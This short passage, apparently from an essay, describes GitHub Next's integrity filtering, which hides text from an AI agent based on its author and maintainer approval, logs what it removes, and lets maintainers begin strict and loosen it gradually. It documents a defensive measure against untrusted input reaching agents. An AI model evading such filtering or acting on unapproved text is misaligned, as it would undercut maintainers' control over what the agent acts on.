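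A company can avoid the suspicion by loosening a filter in small steps and keeping records. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes a filter that hides text from an agent based on who wrote it and whether the project's maintainers have approved it. The maintainers choose how much trust to require, and the software logs everything it removes. They can therefore start with a strict setting, read what the agent missed, and loosen it only if the work requires it. They can also approve a single comment without trusting everything else its author writes.
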